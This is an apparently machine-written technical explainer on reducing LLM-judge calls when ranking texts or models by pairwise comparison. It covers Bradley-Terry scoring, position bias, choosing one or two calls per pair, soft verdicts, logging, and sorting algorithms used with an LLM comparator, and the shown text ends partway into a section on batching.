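# Choosing which pairs to compare: active selection and sorting to reduce LLM judge calls

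## What is being ranked, and why comparing every pair costs too much

Developers and researchers often have to rank texts by quality without an answer key. The texts may be candidate replies to a user, search results, research papers or the output of whole AI models. Many now use a large language model (LLM) as the judge. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides this practice by how many candidates the judge sees at once: one (pointwise), two (pairwise) or more (listwise). In the pairwise form, the LLM judge picks the better of two items. An item can be a response, a document, a prompt or a model, and each recorded verdict is called a comparison.

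Scoring each answer separately would take only 100 calls to the judge for 100 answers, but many judges compare better than they score. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, had FlanT5-3B, a small open model, assess the coherence of machine-written summaries. Its scores from 1 to 10 had a rank correlation of 0.145 with human ratings, while a ranking built from its pairwise verdicts reached 0.512. The advantage looks smaller in recent work, though the task differs. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, asked six open models how hard medical exam questions would be for examinees. Their best judge reached 0.349 with direct ratings and 0.424 with pairs on one exam, and 0.411 and 0.439 on another. Claude Opus 5, a frontier commercial model that gave a single direct rating per question, did about as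 well on held-out questions as the best predictors Xiong and colleagues built from the open models' signals. The extra calls for pairwise comparison therefore need to be justified by a gain in accuracy.

N items form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so ranking 100 candidate answers to one question by comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons. LLM judges also show position bias, a tendency to favour an item because of its place in the prompt, so many users ask about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. This doubles the total to 9,900 calls.

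A hundred items have 100! possible orders. Even if every verdict is correct, a comparison is only guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining orders, so finding the right one takes at least log₂(100!) comparisons in the worst case, which rounds up to 525. Good sorting algorithms come close to this minimum when the comparisons are perfect, but it may not be achievable with an LLM judge, which makes mistakes.

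| Items | Pairs | Calls in both orders | Floor for a full sort, in perfect comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 22 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 525 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 999,000 | 8,530 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 99,990,000 | 118,459 |

Selecting which pairs to compare is hardly worthwhile for ten items, but at 1,000 items, comparing every pair takes almost 59 times the theoretical minimum number of comparisons. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, describes exhaustive judging as "prohibitively expensive" for large sets and adds that it wastes calls on candidates that clearly differ in quality.

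### Four goals

The minimum of 525 comparisons applies to producing a complete order, which is often unnecessary. To send a user a single answer, we only need to find the best one. With perfect comparisons, that takes 99, because each of the other 99 answers has to lose once. A search engine that shows ten results needs the top-k, the k best items, and the order among them may or may not matter. A full order matters when every position has consequences, as in a waiting list.

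Scores with intervals are the most demanding goal. They show how far apart two items are and how certain that estimate is. Some uncertainty remains no matter how many comparisons are made. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many.

Li and colleagues similarly divide judges' outputs into scores, rankings and selections. Real tasks can also fall between these goals. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes that conferences give extra reviews to papers near the acceptance line. This requires only a coarse ordering that separates borderline papers from clearly strong and clearly weak ones, so judge calls spent on ranking the strongest papers precisely would be wasted.

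The number of comparisons also depends on whether the items are single outputs or whole models. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 models on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of 750 difficult user requests. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs, and each pair requires 750 comparisons, one per request, for a total of 173,250 comparisons for one judge and 866,250 for the five judges they tried. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) also compares every pair of agent systems on every shared task, and presents each pair of outputs to the judge in both orders.

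Someone ranking models can therefore reduce judge calls by comparing fewer pairs of models and by using fewer prompts for each pair. A new prompt also provides new evidence about the two models, whereas a judge that always picks its most probable output will mostly repeat its verdict when shown the same two answers again.

### From verdicts to scores

If every item meets every other, the share of comparisons an item wins is a reasonable score. Once the plan leaves pairs out, that share depends on the luck of the draw, because an answer that met only weak opponents looks strong. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item i a score sᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j by the difference of their scores:

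$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1.1 gives 75%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Some papers write the same model as πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), where πᵢ = exp(sᵢ).

Fitting runs the formula backwards. With yₜ equal to 1 if the first item won comparison t and 0 if it lost, and pₜ the chance of a win that the current scores imply, the fit looks for the scores that maximise the log-likelihood:

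$$\ell(s) = \sum_t \left[\, y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t) \,\right]$$

At the maximum, each item's predicted number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number of wins. Suppose answer A beats B in three comparisons out of four, B beats C in three out of four, and A never meets C. The fit puts A above B by ln 3, about 1.1, and B above C by the same amount. A is then 2.2 above C, and the model predicts that A would beat C nine times in ten. Because the fit places all three answers on one scale without a direct comparison of A and C, a design can leave most pairs out.

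The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores are unique up to a constant shift. An item that has won all its comparisons would get an infinite score without a small penalty on large scores, which Xiong and colleagues included in their fit. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a variant for judges that report a probability instead of only a verdict.

According to Xiong and colleagues, a 2024 comparison by Liusie, Raina, Fathullah and Gales found almost no difference between the Bradley-Terry model and counting wins when all pairs were available, and a small but consistent gain for Bradley-Terry when only some were.

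Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same curve but update both players after each game, so the result depends on the order of the games. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the verdicts at once, so their order doesn't affect the scores (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025, *Inclusion Arena*). Both methods assume that one number per item is enough, so they can treat a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, only as chance.

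### Why some pairs teach more

A predictable verdict adds little information. Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows an estimate. Let p be the probability that the first item wins, and let y be 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise. One verdict then adds y − p to the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the score gap. The variance of y − p is p(1−p), which is the Fisher information in the verdict. Wang and colleagues derive the same expression for a leaderboard based on app users' votes, and the algebra is the same for an LLM judge.

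One verdict on an evenly matched pair gives 0.25 units of information about the score gap. A verdict on a pair that splits 90/10 gives 0.09, so that pair needs about 2.8 times as many calls for the same information. Reducing the standard error of the gap to 0.2 takes 100 independent verdicts on an even pair, 278 on a 90/10 pair and about 2,500 on a 99/1 pair.

In a large set, most pairs are lopsided. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) finds that when scores are equally spaced, the chance of an upset falls exponentially with the distance in rank. If 100 answers are spaced 0.1 apart in score, an answer beats the one just below it 52.5% of the time and the one 50 places below it more than 99% of the time. In about 38% of the 4,950 pairs, the higher-scoring answer wins less than 90% of the time, and by the formula above, those pairs hold about 83% of the information in the whole set.

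The formula concerns the size of the gap between two items. Deciding which item is better takes fewer calls when the pair is lopsided. A majority of three independent verdicts names the better item 97% of the time for a 90/10 pair and 57% of the time for a 55/45 pair. Someone who wants only an order can therefore settle lopsided pairs in a call or two, or infer them from other results, but even pairs will use up most of the budget. If two items are nearly equal and their order doesn't matter, it may be sensible to leave them unresolved.

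If we compare only near neighbours, the top and bottom of the list are linked by a long chain of comparisons, and errors accumulate along it. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models and varied the maximum rating gap allowed between paired models. The total variance of the ratings was lowest at an intermediate limit, and with 10,000 comparisons it was 37% lower than with random pairs. In a related simulation, the estimated ratings were closest to the true ones with a limit of about 150 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger model wins roughly 70% of the time. These simulations chose pairs using the true ratings, or something close to them, which nobody has at the start of a real ranking.

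### Designs that fix the pairs in advance

A fixed design chooses all the pairs to compare before the first judge call. Comparing every pair is the most thorough fixed design, and for small sets it is also the sensible one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend it for up to three models, where it takes no more judge calls than comparing each model with an outside baseline.

In an early study from 2023, Liusie and colleagues tested three ways of choosing a random subset of comparisons. They counted (A, B) and (B, A) as two comparisons, so 16 summaries give 240. Random selection draws from all 240, no-repeat selection uses each pair in only one order, and symmetric selection uses each chosen pair in both orders. With FlanT5-3B, averaged over 50 runs, no-repeat selection was marginally better than random selection when fewer than half of the comparisons were made. Symmetric selection came within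 about one point of no-repeat selection on a 100-point correlation scale, even though it covers half as many distinct pairs for the same number of calls. They tested at most 16 candidates at a time and left methods that choose pairs based on earlier results for later work.

Xiong and colleagues tested a sparse design on a larger set of 667 questions from one exam, which form 222,111 pairs. They compared 13,520 of these, about 6%, by repeatedly matching a question with the eligible question that had the fewest comparisons so far, so that each question had about 40. They then discarded comparisons at random and refitted. With 10 to 15 comparisons per question, most judges reached about 95% of the correlation with real difficulty that they reached with 40. More comparisons did not make a weak judge accurate. Gemma 3 27B's correlation rose only from 0.158 with five comparisons per question to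 0.174 with 40.

At that density, 100 answers would need 500 to 750 comparisons, 85 to 90% fewer than all pairs, even if the pairs were chosen at random. An adaptive method that reports similar savings over all pairs may therefore have done no better than random selection, so a sparse random design is the fair baseline. Comparisons per item are a better guide than percentages of all pairs, which don't transfer well between sets of different sizes. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), which ranks research papers with GPT-4o mini, reports a high-quality ranking from under 2% of all possible pairs, but for 100 items 2% is 99 pairs, the minimum that can link them all.

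Of the common designs, comparing every item with one baseline, often called an anchor, takes the fewest comparisons. For the 22 models of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, it takes 16,500 comparisons instead of 173,250. The resulting ranking depends heavily on the anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, as the anchor, the ranking agreed with the all-pairs ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.957, where 1 means identical orders. With o3, the strongest model in the set, as the anchor, agreement fell to 0.818. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so the verdicts on those prompts gave no information about how the other models ranked, which is the effect that p(1−p) describes.

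Even with a good anchor, comparing two models can take many prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model wins 55% of the prompts on which their results differ, it takes 617 such prompts to separate them. Getting that many requires about 1,000 prompts in total with the most informative anchor and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. The researchers advise running a trial on a small sample first, and found that ten prompts were enough to identify the worst anchors.

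Comparing everything with a single baseline works much better for ranking models than for ranking individual outputs. A model is compared with the baseline on hundreds of prompts, which gives it a win rate. Comparing an answer with a baseline answer gives only one verdict, so with 100 answers, 99 comparisons would split the others into those that beat the baseline and those that lost, with no order within either group.

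None of these designs can concentrate calls on evenly matched pairs, because nobody knows which pairs those are until the judge has given some verdicts. An adaptive design uses earlier verdicts to choose which pair the judge sees next. The matching rule of Xiong and colleagues is not adaptive in this sense, because it depends on how many comparisons a question has had, regardless of who won. Sorting algorithms are adaptive, and so is the scheme in *SABER-Math*. It pairs candidates at random in the first round, and in each later round it gives every candidate a new opponent with as similar a number of wins as possible. Twenty such rounds for 100 answers would take 1,000 comparisons, about a fifth of the full set. With an adaptive design, the data depend partly on luck in the early verdicts, which can distort ratings later fitted to the data.

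## Deciding how the judge is asked about each pair

A developer limited to 1,000 judge calls for 100 answers can have the judge compare 1,000 pairs in one order each or 500 pairs in both orders. The first plan gives each answer an average of 20 comparisons and the second gives it 10, whichever algorithm picks the pairs.

### One call or two

In the two-call protocol, the judge sees A before B in one call and B before A in the other. An answer wins if both calls pick it, but the protocol also needs a rule for when they disagree. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) covers pairwise ranking prompting (PRP), which ranks documents by asking an LLM which of two is more relevant to a query. In the rule the paper describes as standard for PRP, the document that the algorithm names first wins only if it wins both calls, and otherwise it loses.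 Suppose the judge always picks the document it sees first. Then A loses if the algorithm asks whether A beats B, and B loses if it asks whether B beats A, so the result depends on which document the algorithm names first. Giving each document half a win when the calls disagree avoids this. A Bradley-Terry fit can use half-wins (with y set to 0.5 in the log-likelihood), but a sorting algorithm needs a definite answer, so it needs a tie-break such as a coin flip.

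In the one-call protocol, the program flips a fair coin to decide which item comes first, calls the judge once, and converts the judge's answer of "first" or "second" back into the name of the item. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a short implementation.

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. A plan that always puts A first will record an 80% win rate, and one that always puts A second will make B look better. With a coin, A wins ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 60% of the time. More generally, if first place adds t to an item's chance of winning and second place takes t away, the two cancel:

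$$\tfrac{1}{2}(q+t) + \tfrac{1}{2}(q-t) = q$$

The cancellation also works across opponents. If an answer is compared with 40 others, the coin flip shifts it by +20 points in some comparisons and −20 in the rest. The average shift is zero in expectation, with a standard deviation of about 3 points over 40 comparisons and 1 point over 400.

Flipping a coin to decide which document appears first doesn't correct any single verdict. If the judge always picks the first document on a certain pair, the coin flip determines the winner, and the recorded verdict looks like any other. Calling the judge twice, once in each order, would expose the contradiction. The problem matters most in designs where one loss has lasting consequences, such as a knockout.

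Two calls in opposite orders also give a slightly more precise estimate for the pair than two calls in random orders. In the example, the variance of the average is 0.10 instead of 0.12. However, the second call could have been used to judge a new pair.

Someone who needs scores as well as an order should know that a coin can compress them. Suppose position shifts the score gap by a constant amount, instead of the win probability. With a true gap of 1.1 and a shift of 1, A wins 89% of the time from first place and 52% from second. The average is 71%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.89. The remedy is to add the display order to the Bradley-Terry model, an extension that *DIAL* (2026) traces to work from 1977. When i comes first, the model becomes

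$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j + \beta)}}$$

and the fit estimates the position effect β together with the scores.

Randomising the order removes only the effect of position. If a judge prefers long answers, a long answer keeps its advantage in either position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparison data alone cannot separate such a preference from quality.

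### Conflicting evidence on random order

Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues tested both protocols on two collections of web search queries. For each query, the judge reranked the top 100 documents from a keyword search. With Flan-T5-XL, a small open model, swapping the order of the two documents reversed the verdict on 20.6% of 1.2 million pairs. The rate was nearly as high for documents more than 20 places apart in the keyword ranking (20.4%) as for those within five places (22.6%).

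They then capped the number of calls and measured NDCG@10, which scores how well relevant documents fill the first ten ranks, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The active ranker in the table concentrates its comparisons on likely top candidates.

| Method | 300 calls, both orders | 300 calls, random order | 500 calls, both orders | 500 calls, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BubbleSort | 56.4 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
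| HeapSort | 23.0 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 68.7 |
| QuickSort | 56.2 | 57.6 | 56.7 | 63.8 |
| Active ranker | 66.1 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |

Random order gives the better ranking in every row, but HeapSort's large gap at 300 calls is weak evidence about the quality of the verdicts, because with two calls per pair HeapSort had made only 150 comparisons and was far from finished. By 500 calls the difference was half a point. When the researchers let the algorithms finish, using the smaller Flan-T5-L on eight collections, asking in both orders gave the better ranking for HeapSort (52.7 against 49.0) and QuickSort (49.5 against 47.3). It also took more calls per query, 1,230 against 860 for HeapSort and 1,954 against 556 for QuickSort. For BubbleSort, random order gave the better ranking and took more calls. The advantage of random order therefore seems to come mainly from covering more pairs within a limited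 budget. Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues also suggest this, but add that they have no theoretical explanation for the gains.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took three AI models at a time and checked, for each user instruction, whether the verdicts on the three pairs of replies fitted a single ranking. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaging over both presentation orders produced 17 to 44% fewer intransitive cases than using a random order. The reduction was smallest when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, random order did slightly better.

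The weaker judge's result depends heavily on how Xu and colleagues counted ties. On more than 96% of instructions, the order of the replies changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts. Averaging two opposite verdicts gives a preference near 0.5, and they treated anything from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie. A set in which A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C then counts as intransitive. When they dropped the tie band, GPT-3.5-Turbo's intransitive cases fell from over 20% of instructions to at most 2%. It can still be a poor judge, because a consistent order can be wrong. Xu and colleagues suspect that once averaging cancels the position effect, other fixed preferences, such as one for longer replies, determine the order.

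The two studies also had different budgets. Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues held the total number of calls equal. Xu and colleagues normally called the judge twice in each order, so four times per pair, to reduce randomness in the model's output. In a follow-up test with 20 models, they used only one of those four calls, chosen at random, and a new cycle appeared among three models. This shows that four calls give a steadier verdict than one, but not whether the same calls would have been more useful on other pairs or other instructions.

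The results are compatible. Asking in both orders makes each verdict more trustworthy, at least with a judge that can tell the answers apart, while asking once in a random order gives more verdicts from the same number of calls. For a long list and a limited number of calls, asking once is the better starting point, and a second call with the order reversed is worthwhile only where a single verdict decides something.

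Both studies used judges that are now old. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) swapped the answers in 439 pairs and found that five LLM judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts. It also tested eight typed decision models, which are cheaper and return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and all eight did change their verdicts. The position effect can be large in fairly recent LLM judges too. In the data from *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders on 795 pairs of summaries, and it chose the second position on 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position in both orders on 106 pairs, and it chose the second position on 68 of them.

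A pilot can show whether a particular judge needs to see each pair in both orders. Lukassen and colleagues send each prompt twice unchanged and once with the answers swapped, then subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change on swapping. If the difference is close to zero, asking in the second order adds little more than repeating the prompt would, and one call per pair is enough. With 200 pairs and a reversal rate of 20%, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough for this decision.

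### Why repeating the same call adds so little

Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable word, so a judge that is wrong about a pair will mostly be wrong again on the second and third calls.

Theorists call such errors persistent. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) defines them as errors where comparing the same two elements again always returns the same result. A judge that is wrong on 10% of pairs is therefore still wrong on 10% of them after three calls each. If errors were instead independent across calls, taking the majority of three calls would reduce a 10% error rate on a pair to 2.8%.

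Real judges at temperature 0 are close to the persistent case, but not identical to it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs. On one benchmark, the rate at which verdicts flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to between 5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5% overall and about 40% on the items where the verdict ever changed, so repeats mostly identify close calls. A highly repeatable judge can still depend on the order of the options. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed its verdict on repetition, but it is also the model with the extreme preference for the option shown second in *BayesJudge*.

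Raising the temperature makes repeated judgments differ more. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 2.8% at temperature 0 and 13.3% at temperature 1. But the extra variation does not necessarily change the underlying error. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how inconsistently a small Qwen3 model treated the same pair. On the harder of two test sets, the inconsistency was 0.379 at both temperature 0.1 and temperature 0.9.

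If the budget allows a second call on a pair, that call should use the reversed order. A nearly deterministic judge is unlikely to add anything new after that, because it has already judged the pair in both orders. A third call is more useful on another pair, with another judge or, when ranking models, on another prompt.

Many published guarantees for ranking algorithms assume that errors are independent, either across different pairs or also across repeated comparisons of the same pair. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) cites a result that quicksort's expected number of misordered pairs grows as n²p, for n items and an error rate of p. Quicksort never compares a pair twice, so it only needs errors on different pairs to be independent. An LLM judge can break that condition too, for instance when one padded answer wrongly beats a series of opponents. Algorithms that repeat a pair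 until the winner is clear also need errors to be independent across repeats. If the judge gives the same wrong verdict each time, these algorithms will select the wrong winner with high confidence.

### Ties and soft verdicts

A prompt can force the judge to choose or let it declare a tie. Xu and colleagues tried both with GPT-4-Turbo on 805 instructions and three closely matched models, asking the judge to reason before its verdict. When ties were allowed, all three verdicts stayed the same after the answer order was swapped on 210 instructions, down from 301. Intransitive cases rose from 47 to 92 when counted without the tie band, but fell slightly, from 153 to 144, when counted with it. Forcing a choice and recording a half-win when the verdicts from the two orders disagree seems simpler, because ties are then based on the judge's observed behaviour.

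Some judges also give access to the probabilities behind their answer. Instead of recording that A won, the program can record that the judge gave A a probability of 0.9. This is a soft verdict. To remove the position effect, *Who can we trust?* averages over the two orders:

$$p'_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{AB} + 1 - p_{BA}\right)$$

Here p_AB is the probability of A when A comes first, and p_BA is the probability of B when B comes first. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, the judge picks a different winner in each order, but A's average probability is 0.65. A rule that uses only the winners ignores that the judge's preference was stronger in one order than in the other.

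Using the judge's probabilities for each verdict can improve accuracy substantially. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B choose between A, B and a tie on pairs with a known better answer. With the same two calls, accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the final verdicts and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before deciding. They also found that a two-option scale without ties worked best overall. Asking the judge to reason first makes the probabilities less useful, because the model then puts nearly all the probability on one verdict. For GPT-4o's pairwise choices, reasoning first reduced the average standard deviation of the distribution from 0.065 to 0.002.

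In a Bradley-Terry fit, the soft verdict replaces the 0 or 1 in the log-likelihood. It is less clear whether this improves the ranking. Xu and colleagues compared their ranking of 20 models with one based on human votes, and the rank correlation was 85.4% with soft verdicts and 84.4% with hard ones, a small difference for so few models. In *Who can we trust?*, hard verdicts often matched or beat soft ones when a single small model was the judge (44.6 against 42.4 for Qwen2.5-7B), but soft verdicts did better when the researchers pooled all eight judges (49.4 against 47.3). The paper attributes this to noise from inconsistent probabilities, which pooling partly averages out. Saving the probabilities and fitting the model both ways takes little extra work.

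The other limit is that the necessary values are not always available, depending on the model and the provider. *Who can we trust?* states that closed models do not expose them, but Xu and colleagues obtained them from OpenAI models, as did Wang, Zhang and Choi.

### What to log for every call

Most of these decisions can be revisited later if the log is complete. Each call should leave a record of the following:

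- The identifiers of the two items and of the task or query, with the exact texts or a fingerprint of them.
- Which item came first. Without this, nobody can estimate the position effect afterwards.
- The raw output and the verdict that the program extracted from it, with ties, refusals and unreadable answers marked as such. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text verdicts could not be parsed, which led to a fixed output format for the main study.
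- The probabilities of the allowed answers, if the provider returns them.
- The judge's exact version, the prompt template, the temperature and the time of the call. A dated version is better than a general model name, which may later point to a different model.
- Whether the verdict came from a new call or from a cache, and which other calls concern the same pair, so that a repeat doesn't pass for independent evidence.
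- The rule that selected the pair, the round or step, and the selection probability, meaning the chance that the design would draw this pair at that moment. The later analysis may need it, and it is often impossible to reconstruct.

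## Sorting items with an LLM as the comparator

A sorting algorithm works with any rule for deciding which of two items goes first. When an LLM judge makes that decision, any standard sorting algorithm can choose which pairs to compare. Sorting saves calls by assuming the judge's preferences are transitive. If the judge has ranked A above B and B above C, the algorithm places A above C without another call, which is safe only if the judge is consistent.

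### Pairwise ranking prompting

In *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) introduced PRP to re-order search results. For each query, they took the top 100 documents from BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, and showed an LLM two documents at a time, in both orders. If the LLM's two answers disagreed, they recorded a tie.

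The most thorough variant compares all pairs of documents and gives a document one point for each win and half a point for each tie. Another variant makes fewer comparisons by using the LLM as the comparator in heapsort. The sliding-window variant is bubble sort stopped after k passes. Starting from the BM25 order, each pass works up from the bottom of the list, compares each document with the one above it, and swaps them if the lower one wins. One pass moves the best document to the top, and ten passes fill the top ten places. Ten passes over 100 documents take 945 comparisons if each pass stops below the places already filled.

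The variants scored as follows on NDCG@10 with Flan-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters. TREC DL is a pair of web search test sets, and BEIR is a benchmark of search collections from different fields.

| Variant | TREC DL 2019 | TREC DL 2020 | Average of seven BEIR collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order, no LLM | 50.6 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| All pairs | 72.4 | 70.7 | 52.8 |
| Heapsort | 71.9 | 69.4 | 49.8 |
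| Sliding window, 10 passes | 72.7 | 70.5 | 53.6 |

The sliding window averages higher than all pairs on BEIR, with about a fifth of the calls, only because of one collection, Touché. On Touché, BM25 alone scored 44.2, the sliding window 37.9 and all pairs 29.7. The LLM made BM25's ranking worse, and the sliding window did less damage because it keeps more of the original order. Without Touché, the averages are 56.6 for all pairs, 56.2 for the sliding window and 53.8 for heapsort. The sliding window is still worth using for the calls it saves, but there is no sign that it ranks better than all pairs.

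The sliding window's result also depends on the order of the list it starts from. When Qin and colleagues reversed the BM25 order on TREC DL 2019, the score for comparing all pairs stayed at 72.4, while the sliding window's score fell from 72.7 to 64.8. With a perfectly consistent judge, ten passes would find the right top ten from any starting order. But a tie leaves both documents where they are, so a good document at the bottom stops climbing at its first tie.

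### Five sorts on the same eight items

Suppose we number eight answers by true quality, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). They start in the order 5, 2, 7, 1, 8, 3, 6, 4, and the judge is always right. There are 28 pairs, and no method can guarantee a full order in fewer than 16 comparisons.

Bubble sort starts at the bottom of the list. Answer 4 beats 6 and moves up, 3 stays above 4, 3 beats 8 and moves up, and 1 stays above 3. Answer 1 then beats 7, 2 and 5 in turn. After these seven comparisons the order is 1, 5, 2, 7, 3, 8, 4, 6, and the top place is settled. A second pass takes six comparisons and moves 2 into second place. Two of them, 4 against 6 and 3 against 4, repeat comparisons from the first pass, so a program that caches verdicts can skip them. The order is complete after the fourth pass, and a fifth pass without a swap confirms it.

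Heapsort arranges the items in a tree in which each item is better than those directly below it, so the best item is at the top. If we fill the tree row by row, 5 is at the top, 2 and 7 are below it, 1 and 8 are under 2, 3 and 6 are under 7, and 4 is under 1. Working from the bottom up, the algorithm compares the two items below each item, then compares the better of the two with the item above and swaps them if the one above is worse. An item that moves down goes through the same check at its new level. Building the tree takes 11 comparisons here and brings 1 to the top. To find second place, heapsort removes 1, puts the last item of the tree (5) at the top and moves it down to its proper level. This takes four comparisons, in which 2 beats 3, 2 beats 5, 4 beats 8 and 4 beats 5.

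In quicksort, one item serves as the pivot, and the judge compares every other item with it. With 5 as the pivot, seven comparisons split the list into 2, 1, 3, 4 above it and 7, 8, 6 below it. These comparisons are independent, so they can all run at once. Each group then gets its own pivot. Comparing 2 with 1, 3 and 4 takes three comparisons, and comparing 7 with 8 and 6 takes two. A last comparison puts 3 above 4. The full sort takes 13 comparisons in three rounds, which is fewer than average because 5 is near the middle. Over all starting orders, quicksort averages about 17 comparisons for eight items, and it needs all 28 possible comparisons if every pivot is the best or worst item left.

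Merge sort builds sorted runs and combines them. Four comparisons produce the runs 2-5, 1-7, 3-8 and 4-6, and three comparisons per merge turn these into 1-2-5-7 and 3-4-6-8. The final merge takes seven comparisons. In each one, the judge compares the best remaining item of each run, and the winner is added to the output, so 1 beats 3, then 2 beats 3, then 3 beats 5, and so on. Merges of different runs can happen at the same time, but the comparisons within a merge have to happen one after another.

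Binary insertion keeps a sorted list and adds one item at a time. It compares the new item with the middle of the list, then repeats this with the half where the item belongs until it finds the item's place. When answer 4 is the last one to insert, the list is 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8. Answer 4 beats 5, loses to 2 and loses to 3, so it goes between 3 and 5. The method suits adding a single item to a finished ranking, such as a new model to a leaderboard, because seven comparisons are enough to place it among 100 others.

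| Algorithm | Comparisons for the full order | Comparisons for the best two |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 28 |
| Bubble sort | 25 (18 with a cache) | 13 (11 with a cache) |
| Heapsort | 28 (22 with a cache) | 15 (13 with a cache) |
| Quicksort | 13 | 10 |
| Merge sort | 17 | 12 |
| Binary insertion | 14 | 14 |

### The top ten of a hundred

Eight items are too few for sorting to matter much, so the next table covers a common search task, finding and ranking the ten best of 100 documents. The calculated figures assume a consistent judge. The measured figures come from *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of three of the algorithms on TREC DL 2019 with Flan-T5-XL.

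| Algorithm | Calculated comparisons | Measured comparisons | What can run in parallel | Is a top ten usable early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4,950 | – | Everything | No |
| Bubble sort, ten passes | 945 | 888 (545 with a cache) | Very little | Partly: each pass settles one more place |
| Heapsort | Up to 300 | 242 | Separate branches, while building the tree | Partly: first place after about 190, then one more every 12 or so |
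| Quicksort, top group only | About 250 | 244 | All comparisons with the same pivot | Partly: a shrinking group of candidates, in order only at the end |
| Merge sort, ten items kept per merge | Up to 330 | – | Separate merges | No: only the last merge covers all documents |
| Binary insertion into a top ten | About 190 | – | Very little | Yes: it always holds the best ten so far |

Quicksort saves comparisons by ignoring any group that lies entirely below the top ten. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this shortcut and the matching one for merge sort, which stops each merge once it has produced k items.

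The figure for binary insertion assumes a random starting order. The program sorts the first ten documents, then compares each new one with the document currently ranked tenth and discards it if it loses. This takes about 115 comparisons if the best ten are already at the front, and up to 475 if the list is in reverse order. A decent first ranking, which search engines usually provide, therefore saves many comparisons.

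Published formulas can understate the number of calls heapsort needs. *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking* (Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) gives the worst case as on the order of k log₂ N calls, which covers removing documents from the tree but not building it. Building the tree takes most of the calls when k is small. Read literally, the formula gives 66 calls to find the top ten of 100 documents, fewer than the 99 comparisons needed to be sure of the single best one.

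Heapsort is a good way to find a top ten, but it is a poor choice for ranking all 100 items because it takes about 1,000 comparisons. Quicksort averages about 650, and merge sort and binary insertion never need more than 573.

These counts assume the sort finishes. If a cap on calls may stop it early, how well the items are ordered at that point matters more than how many calls a full sort would take. Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues favour active rankers in that case, because sorting treats every comparison as equally informative.

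### What batching and caching save

A developer who runs the judge on their own hardware can put a batch of several prompts through the model in one pass. Wisznia and colleagues call each pass an inference, and argue that the number of inferences is a better measure of cost than the number of comparisons. By this measure, a batch of 128 prompts counts the same as a single prompt.

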